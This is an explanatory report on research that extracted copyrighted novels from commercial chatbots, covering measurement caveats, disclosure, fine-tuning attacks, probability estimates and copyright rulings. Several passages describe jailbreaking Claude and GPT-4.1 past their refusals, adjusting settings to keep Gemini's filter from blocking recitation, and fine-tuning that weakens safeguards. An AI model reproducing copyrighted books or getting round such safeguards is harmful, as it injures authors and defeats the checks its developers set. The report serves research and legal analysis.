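The 45 outputs contain about 2.04 million words, of which roughly 1.38 million did not count as matches. Some of these words came from the books but were missed by the scoring, such as repeated passages and chapters in the wrong order. Much of the rest was new prose, which all four models wrote after they departed from the original text, often using its characters and plot elements.

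The researchers' examples of text that was not copied come from GPT-4.1's run on *A Game of Thrones*. They picked random points in the output, read the surrounding text, and searched the novel by hand for its phrases to confirm that it was not copied. In one excerpt, the young knight Ser Waymar Royce faces the Others, inhuman enemies from the frozen north, while his companion Will looks on. He whispers "For the Watch" and falls to his knees in the snow. GPT-4.1 used George R. R. Martin's characters, setting and outline for the scene but wrote its own sentences.

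The researchers did not measure how common such text was or how closely it followed the books, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the excerpts. The nv-recall scores don't distinguish a close retelling from an unrelated story. Claude's run on *The Da Vinci Code* would score 0.8% whether its more than 86,000 unmatched words were a scene-by-scene paraphrase of Dan Brown's plot or a thriller with little in common besides the hero. Grok wrote about 247,000 unmatched words for *A Game of Thrones*, most of the novel's length.

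This gap matters because copyright can protect more than exact wording. Finding out how much of these authors' work the models reproduced, including copying that wasn't word for word, would require a different measurement.

### Figures that disagree

The detailed results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are lower than the headline figures for all four models, probably because the researchers scored these runs more than once. Other percentages in the paper's main text, such as Claude's 97.5% for *The Great Gatsby* and Grok's 1.3% for *A Game of Thrones*, match the detailed results.

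Ahmed and colleagues repeat the four headline figures on their project page without mentioning the discrepancy, and they do not appear to have published a correction or explanation. The safest claim is that Claude returned between 92% and 96% of the book.

The paper has a smaller inconsistency in GPT-4.1's run on *A Game of Thrones*, giving both zero and 226 as the number of matched words. This is slightly awkward because the researchers used the run to illustrate output with no extraction. Their hand search still supports that description of the two excerpts they printed.

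The records of the GPT-4.1 runs also conflict about whether the second phase was run on *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code*. The researchers state that they did not run it because both books had failed the first phase, but their cost figures for the main experiments include second-phase tokens for both. Those tokens may be left over from trials. The researchers report no main-run score for either book.

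### Single runs and chosen settings

Most figures in the table describe a single run. Where the researchers had several runs of the same model and book with the same settings, they generally reported the one that extracted the most text. This suits their question of how much text someone could extract, but it means the figures are not averages and have no margins of error. Even with the randomness set to zero, a company's system can return different text for the same request, so repeating any run could give a higher or lower figure.

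The Gemini results show most clearly how much the settings matter. Gemini often repeated text it had already produced, so the researchers varied two settings that discourage repetition. One lowers a token's probability each time the token appears, and the other lowers it only once, after the first appearance. Three values of each setting gave nine combinations.

Such settings could have a large and uneven effect on recitation. If the penalty is too weak, the model may keep repeating a passage it has already recited. But a novel uses "the", "said" and the hero's name thousands of times, so a penalty on repeated words also makes many correct words less likely. A model must have memorized the text very strongly to keep choosing the right words despite the penalty.

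For Gemini, the researchers chose the settings that worked best on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and used them for the other eleven books too. This may account for part of the drop from 74.0% for *Harry Potter* to under 10% for every other book.

*The Great Gatsby* is one of the books for which another combination did better. Gemini returned 224,118 tokens over all its runs on that novel, only 8,489 of them in the main run shown in the table. If the researchers ran each combination once, the other eight runs averaged about 27,000 tokens, more than three times as many. Longer output is not necessarily more accurate, especially from a model prone to repetition. But the main run's output was too short to score above 11.7%, and at least some of the others were long enough to score much higher.

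The researchers also used *Harry Potter* as the test book when they adjusted the loop for Claude. This probably affected the results, but it cannot be the main reason that three models returned most of the book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of it too.

### Why the researchers did not rank the models

Claude has the highest figure for all twelve books, and the researchers state that they extracted the most text from it. They do not conclude that Claude memorizes more than the other models or that any of the four is more resistant to extraction.

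The researchers tested the models under different conditions, which could easily affect the models' ranking by nv-recall. They jailbroke only Claude and GPT-4.1, and their limit on requests was at least twice as high for Claude as for the others. Server errors cut some of Grok's runs short, and refusals ended all of GPT-4.1's. The ranking would therefore reflect how readily each model complied and how long the researchers kept asking, as well as how much the model had memorized.

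Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate their general argument with medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures indisputably describe what happened to those patients. Concluding that the new treatment is better also requires inferring that other patients would do similarly well, and judging that three-year survival is the right test, given side effects and cost. If the trial had instead compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, the comparison would have been meaningless however many patients took part.

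They argue that success rates for attacks on AI systems must meet two conditions before anyone uses them to compare systems or methods. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which rules out the two-year and three-year mismatch. One published study failed this condition when it compared two jailbreak methods and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. It generated 392 replies to each prompt for the first method and picked the most promising one to judge, but generated only one reply for the second.

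The second condition, measurement validity, is that the scores accurately measure those quantities. Suppose a system's true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge that marks its replies recognizes a share $t$ of real successes but also counts a share $f$ of failures as successes. The expected score is then

$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the expected scores are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. It recognizes 90% of the first system's successes and wrongly counts 30% of its failures as successes. For the second system, it recognizes 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures.

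The main results are hard to compare across models because they come from different numbers of requests and separately tuned settings. They also can't support a general claim that one model memorizes more than another, since the dozen books were picked mostly because Llama had memorized them and don't represent a wider set.

The second condition is less of a problem, because the strict scoring should produce very few false matches. But the scoring can still miss more genuine text for some models than for others. A model that had learned another edition of a novel, or that reproduced chapters out of order, would score lower than one that reproduced the same amount of text but followed the Books3 copy.

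None of this weakens the main finding. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that serve as an "existence proof", which only have to show that something can happen. One nearly complete copy of *1984* is enough to show that Claude could produce it, whatever settings were used for the other models.

The refusal to rank the models is perhaps a little too strict where the gaps are largest. Claude returned 95.5% of *1984* and no other model returned as much as 10%. Scoring can't explain a gap that large, so it is reasonable to say that this procedure worked much better on Claude for that book. The results do not show whether this was because Claude had memorized the book more thoroughly, the settings suited Claude better, or Grok refused partway through and GPT-4.1 refused after the first chapter.

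Some press reports ranked the models anyway. PPC Land's *Stanford researchers extract entire copyrighted books from AI models* includes the warning that the results are not comparative risk assessments, but it also calls Claude the "most susceptible" once past its initial refusals and credits GPT-4.1 with "the most robust resistance". heise's *Autocomplete* lists the four *Harry Potter* scores together without the warning and describes nv-recall as a measure based on the longest identical passage. By that measure, Gemini would have scored about 11% at most, since its longest block was 9,070 words.

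The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* also passes on the researchers' warning, but calls Claude "far more cooperative" than GPT-4.1, although both had refused until the researchers jailbroke them. Its caption to a chart of *A Game of Thrones* gets the order backwards, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini returning nearly the entire novel and Claude only a fraction. Claude returned 16,501 words, Gemini 355, and GPT-4.1 at most 226. The writer seems to have confused the bars showing missing words with those showing extracted words.

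## Disclosure, publication and later experiments

On 9 September 2025, about a week before they finished their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that they had extracted books from the companies' models and intended to publish the results. They gave the companies 90 days before publishing, a common waiting period for disclosing computer security flaws. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. The researchers mention no acknowledgement from xAI.

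Ninety days is often long enough to fix a flaw in ordinary software, but removing a memorized novel from a finished model is much harder. In that time, a company could realistically only strengthen the model's refusals and output filters or withdraw the model.

On 29 November, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disappeared from Claude's chat page. This may have had nothing to do with their message, because companies regularly drop older models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 since May, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code.

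When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The researchers did not name them, so it is unclear whether any company had improved its safeguards in response. They published the paper on 6 January 2026.

### What the researchers released

The researchers released complete output for only two runs, Claude's on the public-domain books *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The output is shown compared with the original text. Matching text is black, words missing from Claude's version are red and struck through, and words Claude added are blue and underlined.

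The researchers withheld the long outputs for copyrighted books and printed only short excerpts, including one from Gemini's run on *The Hobbit* and one from Grok's on *The Catcher in the Rye*. Publishing Claude's output for *1984* would have meant distributing nearly all of Orwell's novel. They keep their copy of Books3 on a university computing cluster, for research only.

To check the scoring of the other 43 main runs, outsiders would have to run the procedure themselves.

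The paper also discloses that Cooper worked full-time for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, until December 2025. The researchers say nobody should attribute the results to Microsoft.

### Newer models

Repeating the experiment exactly would require the same model versions. The researchers recorded dated version names for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but only general names for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. A company can change the model behind a general name, so a later test under the same name might use a different model. Companies often keep selling older models through the API after removing them from the chat page.

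All four companies have since released newer models, which the January figures do not cover. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, xAI released Grok 4.20 in March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September, and in October Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5.

Results from the old models may not hold for the new ones. Larger models tend to memorize more, but developers can remove duplicate text from the training data or add a better output filter. The 50-token averages that some developers publish with new models would not settle the question, because chat models often fail to reproduce memorized text in that test.

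### Fine-tuning on a writing task

In March 2026, Xinyue Liu, Niloofar Mireshghallah, Jane Ginsburg and Tuhin Chakrabarty reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that they had recovered book text from commercial models without using a jailbreak or supplying the book's opening. They used fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a customer's own examples. OpenAI and Google sell this as a service.

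Liu and colleagues divided books into passages of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each. They then trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, to expand such summaries into full text. They gave the trained models summaries of passages from books they had left out of the training examples, and collected 100 replies for each passage.

They tested 81 books by 47 authors. The training examples for 30 of the books came from other works by the same author. The examples for the other 51 came only from works by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of those books.

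Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of a book by the researchers' measure, and no copied run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the average across the three models was 35.2% for the 30 same-author books and 48.5% for the other 51. The second figure is probably higher because that group contains more bestsellers, such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The researchers put the highest scores at 85 to 90%, and the longest copied runs exceeded 460 words.

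#### Why these percentages are not comparable with nv-recall

The 85 to 90% figure is not directly comparable to Claude's 95.8% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, because the two studies measured very different things.

| | nv-recall | Coverage in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest match that counts | 100 words, with small gaps allowed | 5 consecutive words |
| Output compared with the book | One run | 100 replies for every passage, pooled |
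| Information supplied | The first sentence or two of the book | A detailed summary of every passage |
| Order | Must follow the book | Any order |

For a 100,000-word novel, pooling means comparing the book with about ten million words of output. A word in the novel counts as covered if it is part of a five-word phrase that also appears in any of the replies. If that phrase occurs six times in the novel, one match covers all six occurrences.

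Most of the coverage came from short phrases. Liu and colleagues assigned each covered word to the longest match that included it.

| Length of match | Same-author books | Other 51 books |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10 to 19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

They argue that the coverage does not come from short generic matches because 5.6% of it is in runs of 50 words or more. Their table suggests that, for the average book, it does. If only runs of at least 50 words counted, average coverage would fall from 48.5% to roughly 2.7% for the 51 books, and from 35.2% to roughly 0.6% for the same-author books. The minimum for nv-recall is twice as long, at 100 words.

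A few books are exceptions. Runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. In the January study, GPT-4.1 had returned only 0.1% of *The Hunger Games* before refusing. GPT-4o is a different model and worked from a summary of each passage, but its result makes it more likely that refusals hid a good deal of memorized text in GPT-4.1 as well.

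#### How much of the text the models had really memorized

In September 2026, Cooper published a critique, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, arguing that the coverage figures are invalid. They count matches as short as five words, far below the usual minimum of about 37, and any competent writer could produce a phrase such as "two cups on the table". The summaries could also reveal some of the wording, because GPT-4o wrote them at about half the length of the original passages and kept the events in order.

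Liu and colleagues tried to remove wording that the models had copied from the summaries by deleting any stretch of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt. But if a summary contained four consecutive words from the book and the model added the correct fifth, the phrase would still count.

Cooper had also criticized the lack of negative controls, and the version of the paper available in November 2026 includes two. Average coverage was 0.9% when the researchers compared 30 books with other, unrelated books, and 11.1% when they compared the same 30 books with text the fine-tuned models had written from summaries of unrelated books.

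These controls support the claim that fine-tuning brought out some memorized text, since 35.2% is well above 11.1%. But they probably underestimate the number of false matches. A summary of the right passage supplies the characters' names, the setting and the sequence of events, which makes short matches more likely even in a book the model has never seen. A better control would run the whole procedure on a novel published after the models were trained.

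Stronger evidence that the long matches are genuine is that the models often reproduced text from a different passage than the one summarized. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. A summary is unlikely to reveal the wording of a passage it does not describe. Summaries of 23 different passages produced text from the same excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*.

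Another experiment tested whether the models had simply become better at expanding summaries. The researchers fine-tuned them on machine-written stories instead of novels and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Coverage rose only slightly and there were almost no long matches, so learning to expand summaries was evidently not enough by itself. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, however, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's.

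Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorized text. Javier Rando had already shown this on a smaller scale in 2024, when he fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens. The disagreement is mainly about whether the 2026 study recovered most of a typical book. The study's breakdown by length suggests that it recovered a large share of a few popular books and much less of most others.

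#### The same text in different models

The three models tended to score high and low on the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between every pair of models. They also reproduced largely the same words within each book. The overlap between two models was 90 to 97% of a model's agreement with itself, which the researchers used as a ceiling.

Liu and colleagues attribute the correlation to shared training data. This is plausible, since developers draw on many of the same web pages and book collections. But all three models worked from the same summaries, and a phrase that is easy for one model to guess is likely to be easy for the others. Most of the covered words come from short matches, so the correlation is weaker evidence of shared memorization than it first appears. The same calculation for long matches alone would be more convincing.

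The researchers also looked for evidence that the models had learned from complete books rather than excerpts on the web. They searched two collections of web text, totalling over eight trillion tokens, for the 50 longest matches from each book. About 90% of the matches longer than 150 words had no exact copy there. When the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% were missing, so most of the long passages were on the web in nearly the same form. Eighty of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, so the models could have learned them from complete copies. But the search does not rule out excerpts as the source of most of the text.

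#### Fine-tuning and safeguards

Tests on Llama 3.1 405B show more directly what fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards. Meta released versions of the model from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The earlier version reached 92.0% coverage, with matches of up to 2,680 words. The later version, whose parameters still held the memorized text, scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning it on Murakami's novels raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

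Fine-tuning does not remove an output filter, however. Gemini still returned empty replies for several books, including *A Game of Thrones*, *The Da Vinci Code* and *The Hunger Games*, with a notice that it had blocked a recitation. This lowered some of Gemini's scores.

### Estimating the probability of a near-exact copy

Neither study measured how likely a model is to produce a given passage, which affects how often customers would receive copied text. Liu and colleagues counted a match the same way whether it appeared in one reply or in all 100. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues compare a passage with a probability of 0.5 to one with a probability of 0.002. The first should appear about once in two attempts and the second about once in 500.

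Researchers could already calculate the probability that an open-weight model would reproduce a passage exactly. In March 2026, Cooper and colleagues published a way to estimate the probability of a near-exact copy. They still used 50-token suffixes, but accepted any continuation that could be turned into the true suffix by inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens. The rule behind nv-recall is different and applies to much longer passages.

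If $w$ is the true suffix and $\varepsilon$ is the number of edits allowed, the probability they wanted is

$$p_{\varepsilon} = \sum_{v\,:\,\text{dist}(v,\,w)\,\le\,\varepsilon} p(v \mid \text{prefix}),$$

which adds up the probabilities of all the continuations $v$ that are close enough to $w$.

#### Why the obvious methods fail

There are far too many such continuations to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of ways to replace at most two tokens out of 50 is already

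$$1 + 50 \times 31{,}999 + \frac{50 \times 49}{2} \times 31{,}999^2 \approx 1.25 \times 10^{12}.$$

Allowing five edits, including insertions and deletions, makes the number vastly larger. Nearly all of these continuations are nonsense with a negligible probability.

The alternative is to generate many continuations and count how many are close enough. If the true probability is 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and many more to get a reliable estimate. At a probability of 0.001, the threshold these researchers use for extraction, 100,000 samples would contain about 100 hits, give or take 10. That is reasonably accurate for one passage, but covering a whole novel would take billions of samples.

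#### How the search works

Cooper and colleagues adapted beam search, the method that had reproduced *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. At each step, their version extends 20 partial continuations with each of the model's 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 with the highest overall probability. After the last step, instead of cutting the candidates to 20, it discards those that are too far from the true suffix and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

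The restriction to 40 tokens matches a common sampling rule, under which a model samples only from its 40 most probable tokens. The search rescales those 40 probabilities to add up to one, so each candidate's probability is exactly the model's chance of producing it under that rule. The search may miss some near-exact copies but never counts a wrong one, so the total is a guaranteed minimum. It takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

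For memorized text, the search is unlikely to miss nearly everything, although in principle it could. A token that is not the model's most probable one has a probability of at most one half. A continuation with ten such tokens has a probability of at most $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.00098, just below the threshold. Any continuation above the threshold must therefore use the most probable token in at least 41 of the 50 steps, and beam search concentrates on such continuations.

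In a variant of the method, the program also drops a candidate as soon as it contains too many errors to end up close to the true suffix. This leaves more room for promising ones and lets the program stop early when none remain.

#### How much more it found

Llama 1 13B completed the passage about careless people in *The Great Gatsby* exactly with a probability of 0.14. Including the near-exact endings found by the search raised the probability to at least 0.716. A customer who sent that prefix would therefore get the sentence at least almost word for word about five times as often as they would get it exactly.

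The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The table gives the share of passages that counted as extracted under each of four rules.

| Method | Exact copy | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most probable token | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Require a total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing small differences increased the number of extracted passages by about 80% compared with the exact-probability method, and more than quadrupled it compared with the standard test. The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's training, so the increase was not simply due to false matches.

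The gap also grew with the size of the model. In *The Great Gatsby*, the search found 76 passages that the exact method had missed in Llama 2 7B, and 1,606 in Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of these 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was outside the model's top 40. The model's version often differed from the exact text by something as trivial as a space after a dash.

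Cooper and colleagues used these estimates in July 2026 to separate what a model has memorized from what someone could realistically extract. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages making up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any original passage in a new novel by the same author. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that someone could expect to obtain exactly within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% with small differences allowed. The researchers chose 100,000 as an example of a realistic limit. In the January study, Claude had returned 0.8% of the novel. The two models may have memorized different amounts of it, but the Llama result shows that a model can memorize most of a book and still return very little on request.

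#### Why outsiders cannot use it on commercial chatbots

At every step, the search needs the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens for each of 20 partial continuations. The APIs that Ahmed and colleagues used did not provide these probabilities.

Sampling would still be possible but very expensive. At the prices Anthropic charged for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 100,000 replies of 50 tokens would cost $75, and sending a 50-token prefix each time would add $15. Estimating the probability of a single passage of about 38 words would cost at least $90, compared with about $120 for the run that extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter*.

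The companies can read their own models' probabilities, so they do not face this obstacle. Cooper and colleagues plan to explore using the method to check for memorization during training, when a developer could still change the data.

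## The dispute over what the extraction shows in copyright cases

In June 2025, two months before the experiments began, two federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors had sued over the use of books to train language models. Both companies relied on fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh several factors, including whether the use is transformative (gives the copied work a new purpose or meaning) and whether it harms the market for the original. Both judges held that the training was fair use.

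As Ahmed and colleagues point out, both also noted that the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The study provided this kind of evidence, which could matter because a model that reproduces a chapter has not transformed it.

The study probably would not have changed either result, though. None of its thirteen books is by a named plaintiff in either case, and it did not test any of Meta's models. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes an attempt to make Llama 3.1 70B recite *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, for whom the Meta case is named. Prompts of various lengths never produced a near-exact copy. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, used to represent the defendants in both cases, and Cooper co-wrote the book study. They describe the evidence missing from the Kadrey case as evidence of market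 harm, which a recitation of *Harry Potter* would not have supplied.

Neither case is likely to produce an appeals court ruling on fair use soon. Anthropic settled with the authors after the judge ruled that keeping a general library of pirated books was not fair use. According to a July 2026 summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras, no one immediately appealed the Kadrey ruling, and a trial was scheduled on other issues.

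Courts have also rejected the simpler argument that a model, or everything it writes, infringes copyright just because a company trained the model on protected works. Lemley and Cooper list several such decisions, the latest being *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* in May 2026. An author therefore needs evidence about a particular work and a particular model, which an extraction experiment can provide.

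### Two courts that disagreed about the model itself

Some authors and publishers also claim that a model's parameters are themselves a copy of the works it has memorized. If a court agreed, a company would infringe copyright by creating the model, even if no customer received any of the text, unless the company had a defence such as fair use. Each duplicate of the model would be another copy of the works, which would probably be worst for developers of open-weight models, because they distribute the parameters publicly. A court can also order infringing copies destroyed, and the *New York Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

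Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this question in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court held that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, and that both those copies and the lyrics in its replies infringed copyright. Simple prompts had been enough to obtain the lyrics. OpenAI is appealing. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

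The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model and heard different evidence. According to the London judgment, the parameters do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and a single image has only a limited effect on them. That may well be true of most images, but a particular image could be an exception. A typical book also has little effect on a language model, yet Llama 3.1 70B memorized a few books almost in full.

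Both rulings came before Ahmed and colleagues published their study. When Lemley and Cooper wrote their article in 2026, no American court had decided whether a model is a copy.

### How easily the text comes out

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is legally a copy of it. American law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a stable form, from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A film stored as ones and zeros therefore counts. They write that extraction "is a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause." On this reasoning, a jailbreak doesn't affect whether the copy exists, because Claude had memorized *1984* before anyone tried to extract it.

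Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish extraction, in which a user deliberately gets a model to reproduce training text, from regurgitation, in which the model reproduces such text whatever the user intended. The book study measured only extraction.

Lemley and Cooper are more cautious. They expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They themselves would prefer the law to ignore what is inside a model and focus on what it outputs.

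Their argument starts from the requirement that a copy last for "more than transitory duration". A work stored in the model's parameters would meet it, but one that the model assembles anew for each reply would not. They distinguish the two by how much the user has to supply. Nobody would call Microsoft Word a copy of *Hamlet*, even though it contains everything needed to write the play, because the user would have to type the whole text. A stored document can be retrieved with just its file name, and a model that recites a novel when given the first sentence is much closer to that case.

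Lemley and Cooper sort works into three groups. Given a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B recites some books, such as *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, every time, and a court would probably say that it contains copies of them. Other books, such as *Sandman Slim*, do not come out even after thousands of attempts, and the model contains no copy of them in any meaningful legal sense. The hard cases are works that appear only occasionally, perhaps once in a thousand attempts. The other 999 replies were not stored in the model beforehand, so it seems odd to say that the matching one was. Lemley and Cooper conclude that in these cases the model probably contains ingredients rather than a copy.

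They acknowledge a difficulty with this conclusion. Suppose the memorized passage has a probability of one in a thousand, and every alternative one in a hundred million. The passage would still be rare, but it would be 100,000 times as likely as any other reply, so a search for the most probable continuation might return it every time. Whether the passage looked like an occasional accident or a stored file would then depend on the decoding method.

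Lemley and Cooper also write, incorrectly, that Llama's probability of continuing its best-memorized books exactly for 50 tokens is over 95% throughout. Cooper and colleagues had found a probability of at least 50% for only about 43% of *Harry Potter*. Lemley and Cooper may have confused the probability with the book's coverage, which was about 96%. Their conclusion still holds, because Llama did reproduce the whole book.

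They accept an awkward consequence of the test, which is that a model could become a copy when someone invents a better prompt, even though its parameters have not changed. Whether a model contains a copy therefore depends partly on the state of extraction research. Cooper and Grimmelmann avoid this problem, but their approach treats a great many models as copies of many works.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, completely reject the inference that extraction shows copying. They stress that getting text out depends partly on the prompts and on what the user already knows, and they compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may contain information about what a person saw, but a separate system has to turn it into a picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, since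 the model itself generates the text. That seems right for the book study, whose prompts contained so little of the books' text. Their reply doesn't answer the policy argument that copyright law should cover only text that reaches people, though they have some sympathy for it.

### The test applied to three commercial models

Lemley and Cooper work out their test on Llama and cite the commercial results only in footnotes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *1984* is probably the clearest case, because the model returned nearly the whole novel after only six jailbreak attempts. *Harry Potter* took 258 attempts, mostly to get past Claude's refusals. The test's hard cases are those where the model gives the text a low probability, but once Claude complied, it kept producing the right words over hundreds of replies, so the text must have been highly probable. A court applying the test would probably find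 that Claude contained copies of both books.

The safeguards could still matter at a later stage. Courts can disregard trivial copying, and Lemley and Cooper suggest that they might treat a copy as trivial if customers have no practical way to reach it. No court has yet done so for a language model, and Lemley and Cooper cite research showing that such arguments usually fail. A safeguard that failed on the sixth request would give this argument little support.

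Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no jailbreak and returned about three quarters of *Harry Potter*. A copy can infringe if it includes more than a trivial amount of protected text, so the missing quarter would not help Google much. Google could more plausibly argue that the extraction took more than "relatively little effort", since the researchers had to find settings that worked. That depends on whether a court counts the work of finding a method or only the work of repeating it. Lemley and Cooper do not say, but they think better research can change the answer, which suggests that they would count only the work of repeating it.

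Gemini returned a few per cent or less of most other books. For those books, a court would have to apply the test to the recovered passages and decide whether each was long enough to matter.

GPT-4.1 is the most doubtful case of the three. It needed thousands of attempts on *Harry Potter* and refused to continue after the first chapter. On that evidence, a court would be unlikely to find that the model contains a copy of the whole novel, though it might find that it contains copies of passages from chapter one. The chapter-by-chapter experiment recovered more, but it took more effort and more of the book's own text. OpenAI would probably be better protected than Anthropic because its model refused more persistently, even if both models had memorized the same books, which is a strange result for a test of what a model contains.

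### Whether anyone would really read a book this way

A defendant could respond that the experiment was unlike ordinary use. Few customers would ask for an exact copy of a book and then send dozens or hundreds of follow-up requests, let alone automate a jailbreak. Claude's run on *Harry Potter* cost about $120, far more than a paperback, and the result still had gaps. Ahmed and colleagues accept that adversarial use may matter in an infringement case, and they repeat an earlier remark by Cooper and colleagues that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book."

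They reply that two of the four models needed no jailbreak, and that no prompt could have extracted the books if the models had not memorized them.

The first point is strongest for Grok 3, since a customer could have got most of *Harry Potter* from it without defeating any safeguard. It is weaker for Gemini, because the researchers had to change their settings to keep its filter from blocking the text.

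The second point is correct, but it answers a different objection, about whether the model contains a copy rather than how often anyone receives one or whether the author loses sales. The cost of extraction matters mainly to market harm, because a high cost doesn't change whether the output is a copy. Extraction is also not always expensive, and the final Gemini run on *Harry Potter* cost only $2.44.

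Ahmed and colleagues also ask what a company can reasonably be expected to do. Perfect safeguards may be impossible, in which case the law might require only reasonable best efforts. By that standard, Claude's and GPT-4.1's refusals would count in their makers' favour even though the refusals eventually failed, and Google and xAI would have to explain why their models accepted the opening request at once.

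Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that ordinary use is central to the fair use question. He submitted the brief in the OpenAI litigation on 29 October 2026 in support of neither side. One section is headed "Transformativeness is measured by outputs under realistic conditions." He argues more broadly that technical copying, which does not deliver an author's expression to a new audience, is fair use unless it significantly harms the market. On this view, a recitation that only a determined researcher can obtain is weak evidence about the purpose of training.

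Sag's view and Lemley and Cooper's view can both be right, because they address different stages of a case. A court could find that Claude contained a copy of *1984* and still hold that making the copy was fair use, if customers almost never received the text. Lemley and Cooper think that many of the arguments for fair use in training would also apply to a copy inside the model. One difference is that companies sell access to the model but do not sell the training data, and the US Supreme Court has recently given more weight to commercial use.

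Nicholas Carlini, who led the GPT-2 extraction work, makes a similar point in an essay on the legal use of his research. He writes that it is probably wrong to conclude that a model violates copyright simply because it reproduces an entire book.

### How often ordinary users receive copied text

If what matters is how models behave under realistic conditions, the most important number is how often they reproduce training text by accident, which the book study does not provide. Lemley and Cooper write that researchers poorly understand this frequency, and they cite only two studies that come close to measuring it, both in limited settings.

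One of them, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, by Michael Aerni and colleagues, tested popular chatbots on innocuous tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. For some kinds of task, up to 15% of the chatbots' text overlapped with text on the web. The paper counted any exact match of at least 50 characters, about nine words, and many stock phrases are that long. People who wrote about the same things overlapped with the web much less, so the matches are not all inevitable. But a nine-word match is usually far too short to replace a book.

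A stricter count gives a much lower rate. When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue snippets of web text in 2023, only 0.02% of the tokens it generated were part of a 50-token copy. The two figures come from different models and prompts, so the gap between them does not come only from the threshold. But counting short phrases gives a higher rate than counting only long passages, so people can choose a threshold that favors their argument. Neither figure measures how likely a customer who asks about a novel is to receive a page of it.

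Models are estimated to memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training data. This is the share of the training text that researchers could deliberately extract, and it is sometimes confused with how often memorized text appears in ordinary replies.

The companies can measure this much better because they hold records of real conversations. A useful figure would be the share of conversations that contain a long match with a protected book, reported separately for users who asked for the text and users who did not. Replies that the filter blocked would count toward what the model can produce, but not toward what customers received.

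### The OpenAI cases and the latest rulings

These arguments are now before a federal court in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the two companies asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in the authors' cases.

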